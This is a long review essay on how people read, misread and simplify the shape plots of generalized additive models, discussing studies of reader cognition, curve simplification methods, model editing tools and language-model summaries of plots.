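A printed shape plot stays in view, so readers should be less inclined to see a straight line than people who have to remember individual points. The risk is probably greater when someone looks through thirty plots and later summarizes them from memory, because the summary could omit dips that the reader noticed at the time. But the wave results suggest that people may remember a pronounced rise and fall. The study didn't test memory for small dips, and its participants were predicting new points, not reading a finished curve.

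### The explanation a reader would have given

A reader may discount a dip that seems to make no sense but accept an equally small one that fits a familiar story. A general preference for simple curves would not explain this difference, because it would affect both dips in much the same way. *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022) offers a theory that might explain it. In this theory, people initially expect an AI system to decide as they would, and they compare an explanation of its decision with the one they would have given.

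They tested the theory on saliency maps, pictures that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a classification. If an image could be a toaster or a quill and the map highlights the area a person would have picked out for "quill", the person becomes more confident that the system answered "quill". In mathematical form,

belief after the explanation ∝ belief before × exp(−λ(1 − s))

Here s is the similarity between the displayed explanation and the person's own, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The parameter λ sets how quickly support falls as s decreases, and it is the only number the researchers had to fit to people's answers.

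The experiment used 89 images. A control group of 41 people guessed which of two labels the system had chosen for each image, and 46 others did the same with saliency maps. To estimate the explanations people would produce themselves, the researchers had separate groups outline the regions they thought mattered for each label. Without maps, participants guessed that the system had chosen the correct label in 73% of trials, although it had done so for only 30 of the images. The maps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the system was wrong, and slightly less accurate when it was right. Across the images, the theory's predictions of how often people would guess the system's answer had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. That analysis was not preregistered, but the six preregistered hypotheses were also supported.

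Applying the theory to shape plots is a conjecture. Suppose a reader expects risk to rise with age in a straight line, from −1 to 1 over 100 bins. The plot shows exactly that, except for a dip of 0.3 across three bins near a height of 0.6. The two curves have a similarity of about 0.996 on the measure that Yang and colleagues use. If the reader starts out 90% sure that the model has no dip there, and λ is 10, the formula reduces this only to 89.6%, because the plot as a whole looks so much like what the reader expected.

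The same reasoning could explain over-reading. If readers expect a change at 65, when people retire or qualify for a benefit, they can easily accept a small noisy step there because it fits their explanation.

However, the calculation also shows why the theory may not carry over to shape plots. People have to guess which label the system chose from a saliency map, but a shape plot displays the model's contribution at every value, so anyone who looks closely at the dip can be certain it exists, however closely the rest of the curve matches expectations. The doctors in Münster were also about as good at reading plots that contradicted medical knowledge as at reading the others, which suggests that expectations do not simply override what a plot shows. The theory may better predict what readers conclude after a quick look, or whether they find a model believable. Yang and colleagues say that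 using it for tabular data, the kind most GAMs are trained on, requires further testing.

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) gives related support from explanations that highlight words. It argues that readers try to understand a model by analogy with their own minds, and it also considers how visual design and repeated exposure affect their reading. Bar charts and colour corrections brought people's judgements closer to the actual importance scores, which suggests that some misreadings come from the display rather than from readers' prior beliefs.

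### A spike at age 38

The best evidence of over-reading comes from a study in which the researchers had planted a false detail. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use two popular tools, InterpretML's GAM, with its shape plots, and SHAP. SHAP uses Shapley values to explain a black-box model, in this case one made of many boosted trees. Its dependence plots resemble shape plots but describe a model that isn't additive. For both tools, participants also saw feature rankings and explanations of individual predictions.

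The data came from the 1994 American census, and the models predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, to imitate badly filled-in missing values. As a result, the models predicted a spike in income at 38. The spike was narrow but tall, so it should have been easier to notice than most of the bumps discussed so far.

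Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored the data, six with the GAM and five with SHAP. When asked how age was related to income, four expressed some doubt about the spike, under generous scoring that counted any mention of confusion, suspicion or a need for more tests. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems that the researchers had built into the task, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

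One GAM user noticed that age 38 had the most positive influence on income and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." The user described the model correctly but mistakenly treated the clarity of the plot as a reason to believe that 38-year-olds really earn more.

A SHAP user ran further tests, found that average incomes showed the same pattern, and concluded that nothing was wrong. But the tests used the same altered records, so they could only confirm that the records contained the spike. Asking why so many high earners were exactly 38 would have been more useful.

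The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience, using the same data and tools, and asked them what the axes of the plots showed. Only 1.9% accurately explained the score axis of the shape plots or dependence plots, which is about four people if everyone answered. Another 7.5% were partly right, 43% more or less repeated the axis label, and 47.6% did not understand the axis. Many thought the score was the model's prediction or the actual outcome. These figures combine the two tools, so they do not show how many GAM users misunderstood the axis. InterpretML labeled the axis only "Score", which didn't help. Some people who wrote only "score" may have understood more than their answers showed, but anyone who takes the height of one curve for the whole prediction will misread every step on it.

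GAM users did better than SHAP users on multiple-choice questions about the plots, and reported more confidence and less mental effort. For about half the participants, the researchers rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, and GAM users were more sceptical than SHAP users. But few people in any group wrote down a suspicion about the data, the model or the tool. About two thirds rated the model as more ready than not for real use.

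Some participants made up reasons for what they saw. One SHAP user approved of a plot because it gave a bonus to people of working age and penalised others. This comment seems to be about the age plot. If so, it describes the overall shape but leaves out the spike, and it is unclear whether the participant missed the spike or discounted it. The same person thought widowed people earned more because they were likely to have inherited assets. Another participant, whose explanations had rearranged feature names, still put together a story about education, marriage and full-time work that made "actual sense".

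Others took the spike as a reason to investigate. One asked what was happening with the 37- and 38-year-olds. Another, with only two months of experience in machine learning, worried that the model had learned something about one particular group of people, who would eventually grow older. This person didn't know that the researchers had changed the records, but suspected that the pattern might not hold for age in general. More experienced participants tended to read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model, but this finding was exploratory, and some people with years of experience saw no warning signs.

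Every participant worked with data that contained the false spike, and no comparison group saw an age curve with a real jump. The study therefore cannot show whether the participants who questioned the spike could tell a false detail from a true one or would have questioned any sudden change.

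## Making the model simpler

Most of the data scientists who saw the false spike at age 38 did not question it. A developer can remove such details from the model, so that readers don't have to catch them, by retraining it with simpler curves or by editing the curves afterwards. The new plots are as exact as the old ones, but they describe a different model. If a developer fills in the dip of 0.3 at a blood pressure of 177, the predicted risk for the patient in the earlier example rises from 0.21 to 0.27. Whether that makes the model better or worse depends on whether the dip was noise.

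### Counting the bends in a curve

To simplify curves automatically, a program needs a numerical measure of how complicated a curve is. Psychologists who study graphs often count visual chunks, the stretches between one reversal of the trend and the next. Other possible measures are the length of the line and the number of kinks (local maxima and minima).

In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues compared five such measures with people's ratings of mental effort. They fitted three types of GAM to 20 real datasets, which gave them 1,120 plots, and chose 144 that ranged from simple to complicated. At least 12 people rated each plot on the nine-point scale, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The number of kinks predicted these averages best. It explained 73.2% of the variance between plots, and its logarithm explained 86.4%, just ahead of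 the logarithm of the number of chunks (85.7%). The resulting formula is

predicted effort = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + number of kinks)

A curve with 4 kinks gets 3.9, one with 6 gets 4.4, and one with 50 gets 7.1.

A kink has no minimum size under the definition. A curve that rises all the way has no kinks and a predicted effort of 1.7. One dip adds a maximum and a minimum, which raises the prediction to 3.2, whether the dip is 0.3 deep or 0.001. On a curve that already has 50 kinks, the same dip raises the prediction by only 0.05. A jump in a rising curve adds no kinks, however tall it is, because the curve never turns downward.

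(The definition of a chunk has no minimum size either, so the two counts should rank all plots in the same order. They did not, so the programs that computed them must apply some rule that the definitions leave out.)

The length of a curve does depend on the size of its details. In a staircase drawn with its vertical edges, a dip of depth d adds 2d to the length. Length explained less of the variance in the ratings than kinks did (69.4% after taking logarithms), but it predicted about as well which of two plots a person would find harder. It was right 78.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for kinks, or 79.9% if half of the ties count as correct. Size may therefore matter more to readers than the success of the kink formula suggests.

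Kruschel and colleagues suggest that developers could use the formula during training to reduce readers' effort while keeping the model's performance. But removing the only dip from an otherwise smooth curve lowers the predicted effort by 1.5 points, while removing 20 of the 50 kinks from a jagged curve lowers it by only 0.7. A program that followed the formula would therefore remove the lone dip first, even though such a dip is often the detail most worth investigating.

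The figure of 86.4% describes average ratings, and averaging hides much of the disagreement between individuals. The researchers excluded 26 of their 83 recruits for getting at least one of five questions about line charts wrong, so the formula describes people who read graphs well. They also removed all context from the plots. A doctor who knows that a curve shows blood pressure might find a dip near 175 easier to take in, or more troubling. The formula predicts perceived effort, which is not the same as understanding. A preliminary analysis found that more people misread values on plots with a higher predicted effort, but reading off values is a weak test of understanding.

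### COGAM and the cost of reading

An earlier method uses a count of chunks to choose the model itself. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, give each feature one of three roles: it can have a curve, it can have a straight line, or it can drop out of the model. The features with straight lines share a single "lollipop" chart, in which a bar with a dot at its end shows how much the prediction changes per unit of the feature. The reading load of the whole display is

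number of curve chunks + α · (number of straight lines drawn as graphs) + β · (number of lollipop bars)

To estimate the weights α and β, the researchers timed 305 online workers as they studied and tried to memorise one of 27 versions of a house-price model. The versions had 4, 8 or 12 features and different mixtures of curves and straight lines. According to the fitted equation, each chunk of a curve adds about 4% to the reading time, each straight line drawn as a graph adds 7%, and each bar adds 5%. (The published weight for a bar, 0.686, compares it with a straight line, but the formula calls for a comparison with a chunk, which would give about 1.2.)

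The timings support the claim that people need less time when there are fewer graphs, but they are weak evidence that smoothing a curve saves time. In the original analysis, each additional curve made people slower, but for a given number of curves, each additional chunk was associated with slightly faster reading. The number of chunks per curve hardly varied in the study, so the researchers merged the two effects into one figure per chunk.

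Once the weights are set, the program fits spline models with the usual penalty on wiggliness for many combinations of the three roles, rather than minimising the reading load directly. It first drops the features that carry the least information about the outcome. Of the rest, it gives straight lines to those whose relation with the outcome is closest to linear, and curves to the others. As features drop out or become straight, the remaining curves tend to become wigglier to make up for the lost accuracy, so the program raises the minimum penalty as it goes. It then computes each model's reading load and its accuracy on held-out data, and the developer chooses a model from a scatter plot of the two.

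On two of four datasets, some COGAMs were about as accurate as the full GAM and had a load as low as that of a sparse linear model, which uses only a few features and straight lines. On a third, reducing the load also reduced accuracy. On the fourth, house prices in Ames, Iowa, the sparse linear model was slightly more accurate than the GAM, which suggests that many of the features have a nearly linear effect. Some COGAMs still matched the linear model's accuracy with a lower load, apparently because a few curves could replace a larger number of straight lines.

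For the main experiment, Abdul and colleagues used Boston house prices and picked a COGAM that combined the GAM's accuracy with the linear model's load. Of the 1,858 people who started, 398 passed a test of graph reading, though the group sizes in the paper add up to only 381. Each participant studied one of the three models, then drew some of its curves from memory or set the weights of its bars. With the display back on the screen, they then worked out how much the price would change if one feature went from one value to another.

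People read the COGAM as quickly as the linear model and faster than the full GAM, and they reproduced it more accurately from memory. One person who had seen the full GAM said some factors "didn't seem much different from random noise". But people who saw the full GAM gave the best answers about changes in price, followed by those who saw the COGAM and then those who saw the linear model. Ratings of mental effort averaged 5.77 out of 7 and did not differ significantly between the groups, perhaps because each person saw only one model.

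The memory result is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers compared each drawing with the model the participant had seen. A straight line is easier to redraw than a wiggly curve, even if the curve is closer to real house prices. They also defined a score for how closely a drawing matched actual prices, but the group difference they report is for the match with the displayed model.

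The result for changes in price may be due to the bars rather than the simplification. With a bar, the reader has to multiply the weight by the size of the change instead of subtracting one height from another on a curve, and some participants complained about the arithmetic. In the bicycle experiment by Tan and colleagues, however, people computed changes better with a linear model than with curves. For this task, the way a display presents its numbers seems to matter at least as much as the number of bends in its curves.

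### Smoothing, monotonic curves and fewer steps

Developers have other ways to simplify a curve, and each removes a different kind of detail.

Smoothing a curve shrinks its abrupt changes. With splines, the developer can raise the penalty on wiggliness or, as *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) describes, use fewer basis functions, the building blocks of the curve, so that it can bend less. Curves made of steps need a different method. One of the models in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) learns its steps by boosting and then smooths them in three passes. In each pass, a step's new height is 60% of its old height plus 20% of each neighbour's. After three passes, a dip of 0.3 that is one step wide shrinks to 0.11, and a sudden jump of 0.3 becomes a ramp whose largest rise between steps is 0.11. The weights are the same for a step with 20 patients and a step with 20,000, so this smoothing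 shrinks real details as much as noise.

A monotonic constraint allows a curve only to rise or only to fall. Isotonic regression can impose this by averaging neighbouring steps that break the rule, weighted by the number of records in each. If a curve has to rise but a step at 0.5 with 300 patients comes just before a step at 0.2 with 100, both move to 0.425. The constraint removes every dip, including the fall in risk at very high sodium levels, which the treatment records help to explain, but it keeps all upward jumps, even false ones.

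Developers can also penalise the number of steps, as Zhong and colleagues do, so that the program keeps a step only if it reduces the total misfit by more than a fixed penalty. For the two bins with 20 and 26 deaths, separate heights reduce the total misfit by 0.44, or by 44 with 100 times as many patients and deaths. With a penalty of 2, the program would merge the bins in the small sample and keep them apart in the large one. This is appropriate because the large sample gives stronger evidence that the bins differ, but it works only if the program adds up the misfit over all records instead of averaging it.

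### One peak per heatmap

Pairwise terms are harder to simplify because a heatmap can be irregular in two directions. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) replaces all the curves and heatmaps with a small number of heatmaps that each contain a single hill or valley. Eight numbers describe each one: its height, the two coordinates of its centre, its angle, and how far it stretches in each of four directions. Training also chooses the two features for each heatmap. Because the result depends on the random starting point, the program trains the model ten times and keeps the version that fits the training data best.

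The table below compares a BAM that has 15 heatmaps with three other models. The figures for the first three datasets are typical errors, so lower is better. The figures for the others are AUCs, so higher is better.

| Model | California house prices | Bicycle rentals | Wine quality | Titanic survival | Income | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.728 | 141.9 | 0.755 | 0.855 | 0.907 | 0.825 |
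| EBM, curves only | 0.550 | 99.8 | 0.698 | 0.857 | 0.928 | 0.829 |
| BAM | 0.589 | 66.0 | 0.721 | 0.869 | 0.912 | 0.824 |
| EBM with pairwise terms | 0.462 | 49.4 | 0.667 | 0.865 | 0.929 | 0.831 |

Koike concludes that BAM is about as accurate as an ordinary GAM and approaches the accuracy of models with pairwise terms. The bicycle data support this best, because they contain strong interactions that single curves cannot represent. But on four of the six datasets, BAM did slightly worse than an EBM without any pairwise terms, and on the diabetes data it did no better than a linear model. Its lead on the Titanic data is much smaller than the variation between test runs.

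Koike argues for BAM on the grounds that practitioners cannot meaningfully interpret the irregular heatmaps of an EBM. The paper supports this with example plots but has no experiment with readers. The doctors in Münster complained about heatmaps, but they judged statements about heatmaps roughly as well as statements about curves.

Each BAM heatmap is simple, but a reader still has to add them up. In a small version with three heatmaps for survival on the Titanic, sex and ticket class each appear in two. The California model has 15 heatmaps for 8 features, so a feature appears in almost four on average. Several overlapping hills can add up to a surface as irregular as any in an EBM. They could also partly cancel each other out, like the blood pressures in the left and right arms. Koike leaves this problem to future work.

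### Redrawing a curve by hand

All these methods apply one rule to a whole curve. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) instead lets a person select part of a curve on the screen and change only that part. The person can drag the selected steps up or down, level them with a neighbour, draw a straight line across them, make them monotonic or delete their effect. The tool then shows how the edit changes the model's accuracy, overall and for the people affected, and which other features those people tend to share.

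Their demonstration uses a model of pneumonia deaths trained on 14,199 patients. Its age curve drops so far after 100 that the oldest patients get the same score as people 30 years younger. The researchers suggest several explanations, including that there are few patients of that age and that people who live that long may be unusually robust. Without good evidence of unusual robustness, they propose giving the oldest patients the same score as those aged 98 to 100. This edit affects 28 of 5,000 test patients and adds two errors, both for survivors whom the model now predicts will die. Such errors do little harm in a model that decides who gets a hospital bed. The affected patients are disproportionately women, because women live longer.

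The researchers also draw a straight line across ages 81 to 87 to remove an abrupt increase in risk between 86 and 87, and they set the asthma score to zero. Wang and colleagues present all this as a hypothetical scenario and warn that the tool cannot stop people from introducing harmful bias or manipulating a model on purpose. In a later paper, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), seven data scientists tried the tool on a model of loan defaults after an eight-minute tutorial, then completed a usability survey and an interview. This kind of study can show whether people can edit a model and like doing so, but not whether their edits are right.

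Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) went much further in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions*. They started with an EBM trained on data from the 2011 earthquake in Christchurch, New Zealand. It predicts where the ground will spread sideways, which can happen when shaking turns wet soil into something like a liquid. The ground spread at 42% of the 7,291 sites in the data. Some of what the model learned contradicts physics. For example, it gives a lower risk to sites where the groundwater is less than 0.7 metres deep, although shallow groundwater should make spreading more likely.

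They edited the curves for groundwater depth, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest river. For each curve, they took 100 points, kept those that matched their expectations, and tried to fit a smooth S-shaped function to them. The S-shape fitted badly for distance to the river, so they drew a step by hand. For the heatmaps, they added up the new curves for each pair of features, rescaled the result to the range of the old heatmap, and replaced every cell that differed by more than 40% of that range.

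Editing lowered the model's accuracy on test sites from 0.80 to 0.75 and its AUC from 0.88 to 0.80. The edits corrected 56 predictions and made 109 correct ones wrong. One of the 109 was for site 2639, which is close to a river and shook hard but did not spread. The original model predicted this correctly, mainly because its heatmap for distance and shaking contributed −3.7. In the edited model, the same heatmap contributes +3.2. Hsiao and colleagues argue that the edited model's reasoning is nevertheless better because it agrees with physics.

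This position is sensible for some purposes, but the evidence does not show that they removed noise. Only 21 training sites had groundwater shallower than 0.7 metres, and two of those spread. If the 21 sites had been independent draws from the whole dataset, two or fewer would spread about once in 700 tries. Nearby sites probably resemble each other, so chance is more plausible than this figure suggests. Hsiao and colleagues suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, kept these sites stable. If so, the edit deleted a real pattern in this part of Christchurch, though groundwater did not cause it.

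Whether the edit was wise depends on where people will use the model. The original is better for predicting which sites spread in 2011. The edited model may well be better in another city with different soil, because it relies on physics that still holds there rather than on a local pattern. The test sites all come from the same earthquake, so they cannot show which model would work better elsewhere, but data from a second earthquake could.

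### A model for each reader

Developers can also let readers decide how simple a model should be. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* tests this with 108 people who had management experience and played a manager at a bicycle-rental company. The researchers prepared 92 EBMs of similar accuracy. The models differed in the number of bins (8, 16 or 256), the number of pairwise terms, the features they left out, and whether the curves for temperature and wind speed had to be monotonic.

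Participants looked at a series of models and rated how helpful each was. For 53 of them, a program used the ratings to estimate which settings each person liked, chose the next models to show accordingly, and finally selected a model for that person. The other 55 got a model at random. Everyone then wrote down five insights for the company.

The 53 people ended up with 44 different models, but about 40 would be expected if the program had picked models at random. The count therefore provides almost no evidence about people's needs, although the researchers take it as a sign that needs differ between users. The ratings are better evidence. Hardly anyone liked models in which only the wind-speed curve had to be monotonic, while opinions were split when both curves had to be.

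Personal models did not lead to better insights. Participants with a personal model averaged 1.82 points out of 6 per insight, and the others averaged 1.88. The groups also did not differ significantly in how useful or easy they found their model. Insights earned points for being specific, using the business context and combining several variables, but not for being true, so somebody who built a detailed plan around a false bump could have scored well. The study therefore gives no reason to expect people to understand a model better when they choose how simple it is, and it does not show whether they might choose a model that hides something important.

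### What accuracy cannot settle

There is a good case for simpler curves where data are thin. With 200 patients in each bin, the best estimate of the true size of a plotted jump of 0.3 was only about 0.025, so flattening the jump should improve predictions and remove a feature that readers might misinterpret.

Similar accuracy before and after simplifying a model is weak evidence that the deleted details were noise, though developers often use it to justify the simpler model. Suppose the dip at high sodium levels is real and covers 1% of patients, whose true risk is 0.21, and a smoothed model predicts 0.27 for them. The misfit (logistic loss) rises by about 0.01 for each of these patients but by only about 0.0001 on average across all patients, which no ordinary comparison would detect. If the dip is false, removing it improves the average by about the same amount. Yet with the earlier admission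 cut-off of 0.25, the edit changes the decision for all of these patients.

Checking the affected patients separately is more informative, but it takes about 200 of them for the difference between 0.21 and 0.27 to be twice its standard error. The edit to the age curve in GAM Changer affected 28 test patients, so their outcomes were unlikely to show whether the edit was right.

When there is too little data to determine part of a curve, the reviewer fills it in based on their own beliefs. That may be the best option available, as with asthma, where the curve's correct height could not be determined from the records. But the plot then can't be used as independent evidence for those beliefs. Hsiao and colleagues point out that risk in their edited model rises steadily with the strength of shaking, as expected from physics. It rises because they chose points that agreed with physics and fitted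 them with a function that can only rise.

An expert who later sees such a plot without knowing its history could easily take it as confirmation from the data. It is also safer to examine the detailed model before simplifying it, and to keep it afterwards. If the pneumonia researchers had smoothed the odd heart-rate curve before looking at it, they might never have discovered that the normal heart rates were missing. GAM Changer makes it fairly easy to keep the detailed model, because it saves every version of an edited curve, with a note in which the editor can explain the change.

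## Simplifying the picture or the summary

A developer can also keep the detailed model and simplify only what readers see, by drawing a smoother curve or writing a sentence such as "risk rises with blood pressure". The predictions don't change, but the curve or sentence no longer describes them exactly.

### A dip that the picture leaves out

Suppose a feature's contribution rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 50 to 1.0 at x = 100, except between 80 and 85, where it is 0.4 below that line. A smoothed picture shows only the straight line. Two patients have x = 76 and x = 82, and for each of them the rest of the sum is −1.

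| | Patient at 76 | Patient at 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the model | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Model's probability | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Contribution in the picture | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Probability according to the picture | 0.38 | 0.41 |

The model assigns a higher risk to the patient at 76 than to the patient at 82, but anyone who relies on the picture will think the opposite.

Even if the dip is noise, the hospital's software will still use 0.32, and a doctor looking at the picture couldn't see why. This can't happen with a COGAM or a monotonic model, because their predictions come from the simpler curves themselves. Simplifying the picture also differs from discounting, where the reader has at least seen the dip.

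### How wrong is the picture?

The developer has both curves and can easily calculate how far apart they are, but the answer depends on the measure. If 3% of cases lie in the dip, the average error is 0.03 × 0.4, or 0.012 log-odds, which seems negligible. The largest error is 0.4, which can change a probability by almost 10 percentage points.

A third measure is how often the picture reverses the order of two cases' scores, when the cases are picked at random and assumed to differ only in this feature. If the other 97% of cases are spread evenly over the rest of the range, the order is wrong for about 2% of all pairs, and for nearly 40% of pairs with one case inside the dip and one outside.

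Which of two pictures is better can depend on which of these measures is used. The table below treats the same curve as a staircase with steps one unit wide and adds two more pictures of it. One is a moving average, which replaces each step's height with the average height of that step and the five on either side. The other keeps the dip but is 0.03 too high everywhere.

| Picture | Average error | Largest error | Reversed comparisons |
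|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, no dip | 0.012 | 0.40 | 2% |
| Moving average | 0.030 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Exact shape, 0.03 too high | 0.030 | 0.03 | 0% |

The straight line has the smallest average error and the largest maximum error. The moving average and the curve that is slightly too high have the same average error, but the moving average reverses 4% of comparisons and the high curve reverses none. The moving average also misplaces the dip, putting its lowest point at 79, where the model's contribution is 0.58 and has not yet started to fall.

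*LineSmooth* (Rosen and Quadri, 2020) reports a much larger comparison of this kind for ordinary line charts. Rosen and Quadri applied 12 smoothing methods to 80 datasets, adjusted the methods so that the resulting lines looked about equally complicated, and calculated eight measures of what each line had lost. These include the total and largest error, the change in the peaks, and how well the smoothed line preserves the order of the values. No method was best for every task. On a recording of brain activity, for example, the methods that best preserved individual values were mostly not the ones that best preserved the highest and lowest points. Keeping one point out of every few and joining them up, which is common because it is easy, did poorly overall.

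Some of the methods let the developer control the kind of error that matters. Douglas–Peucker starts with a straight line between the endpoints and repeatedly adds the point furthest from the current line, until every point is within a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.1, it could not leave out a dip of 0.4. The method in *TopoLines* (Rosen, Suh and colleagues, 2019) flattens small peaks and valleys and keeps large ones, so it would also preserve the dip. But it goes by height alone, so it would keep a deep dip based on 20 patients and delete a shallow one based on 20,000.

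Measures for line charts usually give each point along the line the same weight. Patients are not spread evenly along the axis of a shape plot, so the measure should instead weight each point by the number of patients there. The dip covers a tenth of the axis, so the average error is 0.04 if every part of the axis counts equally, compared with 0.012 if every patient does.

A small average error on each curve is also less reassuring when there are many curves. If thirty simplified curves each leave out a dip that covers 3% of patients, and the dips affect patients independently, about 60% of patients will be in at least one of them.

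### When the cases change

The average error depends on which patients are included. In a clinic where 30% of patients fall between 80 and 85, the straight line's average error is 0.12, ten times as large, even though the model and the picture are the same.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found a similar problem in small Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They trained the networks to predict closing brackets in long strings of nested brackets, then compressed the part of each network that finds the earlier bracket to match. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, a heavily compressed version made almost identical predictions to the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the compressed version often made different predictions.

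This did not always happen. One simplification that did not depend on the training data matched the original on new patterns and did slightly better with deeper nesting. In code completion, compression caused larger disagreements in unfamiliar programming languages but not in more deeply nested Java. Friedman and colleagues note that their models were small and that they simplified one component at a time.

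Nobody can test every possible string of brackets, but the developer of a GAM, or anyone else who has the model, can subtract the simplified picture from the curve at every value, including values that no patient has had yet.

### What people infer from an easy picture

Smoothing can help people read a plot. *ASAP* (2017) presents a method that smooths time series with a moving average, choosing the window width to remove roughness while preserving large, lasting deviations. In an experiment with 700 online workers, people were 21.3% more accurate and 23.9% faster at finding the unusual stretch of a series in these plots than in plots of the raw data. This is good evidence for smoothing when the feature of interest is broad and hidden by jitter, but not when it is a narrow dip, which smoothing can remove along with the jitter.

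People also have to realise that a simple explanation leaves things out. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models used medical measurements such as glucose and body-mass index to classify a person's risk of a chronic disease as high or low. About half the participants saw explanations of a logistic regression and the rest saw explanations of a decision tree. Everyone saw four types:

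- a decision surface, which maps how one person's result changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed
- a bar chart of how important each feature is to the model overall
- a counterfactual, which is a sentence describing changes that would have altered the result
- the model itself, as an equation with its coefficients or as a tree

For each type, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the correct answer for the other was "cannot infer". For instance, a decision surface for glucose and body-mass index shows how those two features affect the result, but not whether they matter more than the other five.

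The paper reports most of the scores below. It gives the second score as a number only for counterfactuals, so the other three second scores are estimates from its regression results.

| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Correctly chose "cannot infer" |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

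Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. The scores for decision surfaces and feature importance, which participants rated the easiest to understand, fit this conclusion. But they compared only four types of explanation, and only counterfactuals clearly differed from the rest on the "cannot infer" statements. Participants who understood more of what the explanations showed also did not do significantly worse on the statements that went beyond the explanations.

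Participants may also have avoided "cannot infer" in general. On average, they chose it for 1.9 of the eight questions, although it was correct for four. Combined with the scores above, this means that, averaged over the four types of explanation, they chose it for roughly 28% of the questions where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong.

With feature importance and the model itself, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were significantly more confident than people who recognised that they couldn't tell, but with decision surfaces the difference was not significant.

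The decision surface is the closest of the four to a shape plot, since it shows how the output changes along a feature. That makes it worrying that only about a quarter of people recognised its limits, even though 85% read it correctly. Someone reading a shape plot could make a similar mistake by concluding from the age curve alone that age is the model's most important feature.

A smoothed curve causes a different problem. The explanations in the study were all accurate, and people went wrong by inferring more than they contained. Someone who reads 0.64 at x = 82 off the straight line has read the picture correctly, but the picture itself is inaccurate. The study gives some reason to doubt that readers would suspect a missing dip, but it did not include any GAMs or compare smoothed pictures with detailed ones.

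### Summaries in words

A sentence can leave out even more than a smoothed line. "Risk rises with x" omits the curve's heights, and if the curve has a dip, readers cannot tell whether the writer overlooked it or thought it unimportant. But a sentence can also be exact: "The contribution rises by 0.02 per unit from 50 to 100, except that it is 0.4 lower between 80 and 85." A curve with hundreds of irregular steps has no short, exact description, so the writer has to choose what to mention.

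Language models can now write these summaries. In *Data Science with LLMs and Interpretable Models*, Bordt, Lengerich and colleagues (2024) tested two OpenAI models from 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 31 graphs from EBMs. They gave the models each graph as a text list of intervals and heights instead of an image.

| Task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the height at a given value | 3 of 75 | 64 of 75 |
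| Recognise a graph that only rises or only falls | 2 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Find the largest jump | 9 of 31 | 27 of 31 |

GPT-4 also wrongly described 9 of 50 other graphs as only rising or only falling. Bordt and colleagues call most of these "honest mistakes", because the graphs were almost monotonic. A rising curve with one small dip is also almost monotonic, so the same error would leave the dip out of a summary.

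GPT-4 noticed some surprising details when asked to look for them. It pointed out that the pneumonia model's risk curve falls at very high creatinine levels, and suggested that there might be too few patients at those levels or that those patients might receive more aggressive care. A clinician rated the answer as accurate and potentially useful. Both hypotheses are sensible and resemble ones researchers have proposed for intensive-care patients, but GPT-4 had no treatment records to check them against.

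Bordt and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 was describing the graph or repeating what it had learned in training. In a model of survival on the Titanic, they swapped the values for men and women. GPT-4's description changed to match the altered graph, and it called the result counterintuitive. Its descriptions also matched the graphs when the researchers turned a model of iris flowers upside down. These are only two examples, and the researchers call the evidence far from conclusive.

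They describe everything in GPT-4's summary of the whole pneumonia model as correct, but this checks only what the summary includes. A summary consisting only of "risk rises with age" would also pass, however many dips and jumps it left out. To measure omissions, researchers could list the important details of each curve in advance and count how many appear in the summary, or give people only the summary and ask them to predict the model's output.

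The scores in the table are out of date because language models have improved a lot since 2023. There seems to be no published repeat of these tests with models from 2025 or 2026. Newer models would probably be much better at reading values, but there is little reason to use them for that, since an ordinary program can look up heights and find the largest jump without mistakes. Deciding which details a reader needs to know is harder, and better scores at reading values would not show that a model does it well.

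*Elicitation Matters* (2026), which studies a related task, suggests checking a language model's words and numbers separately. In one experiment, a model saw a few points from an unknown function, predicted further values and described the trend in words. In some trials it predicted values that rose in nearly a straight line but called the trend unclear. In another, the points it saw were rising, but it chose the label for a falling line. These are individual examples with very few data points, so they do not show how often a model would misdescribe a complete shape plot.

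Details can also be lost before the language model writes anything. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system for energy data that explains a neural network's predictions in plain language. Its language model receives the prediction, a ranked list of the features that contributed most, and other results from SHAP and a similar tool called LIME, but not images of the plots. If a developer summarised a GAM from a ranked list like this, the language model could report that x was important but would have no information about a dip in the curve for x.

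### Putting back what the picture omits

The most direct remedy is to draw the residual, the model's curve minus the simplified one, in a second panel below the picture. In the example, the residual would be −0.4 between 80 and 85 and zero everywhere else. Adding the two curves gives back the model's exact curve. For a jagged curve, the residual would also be jagged, but a reader could quickly see whether it is large anywhere. No published experiment seems to have tested this on readers of shape plots.

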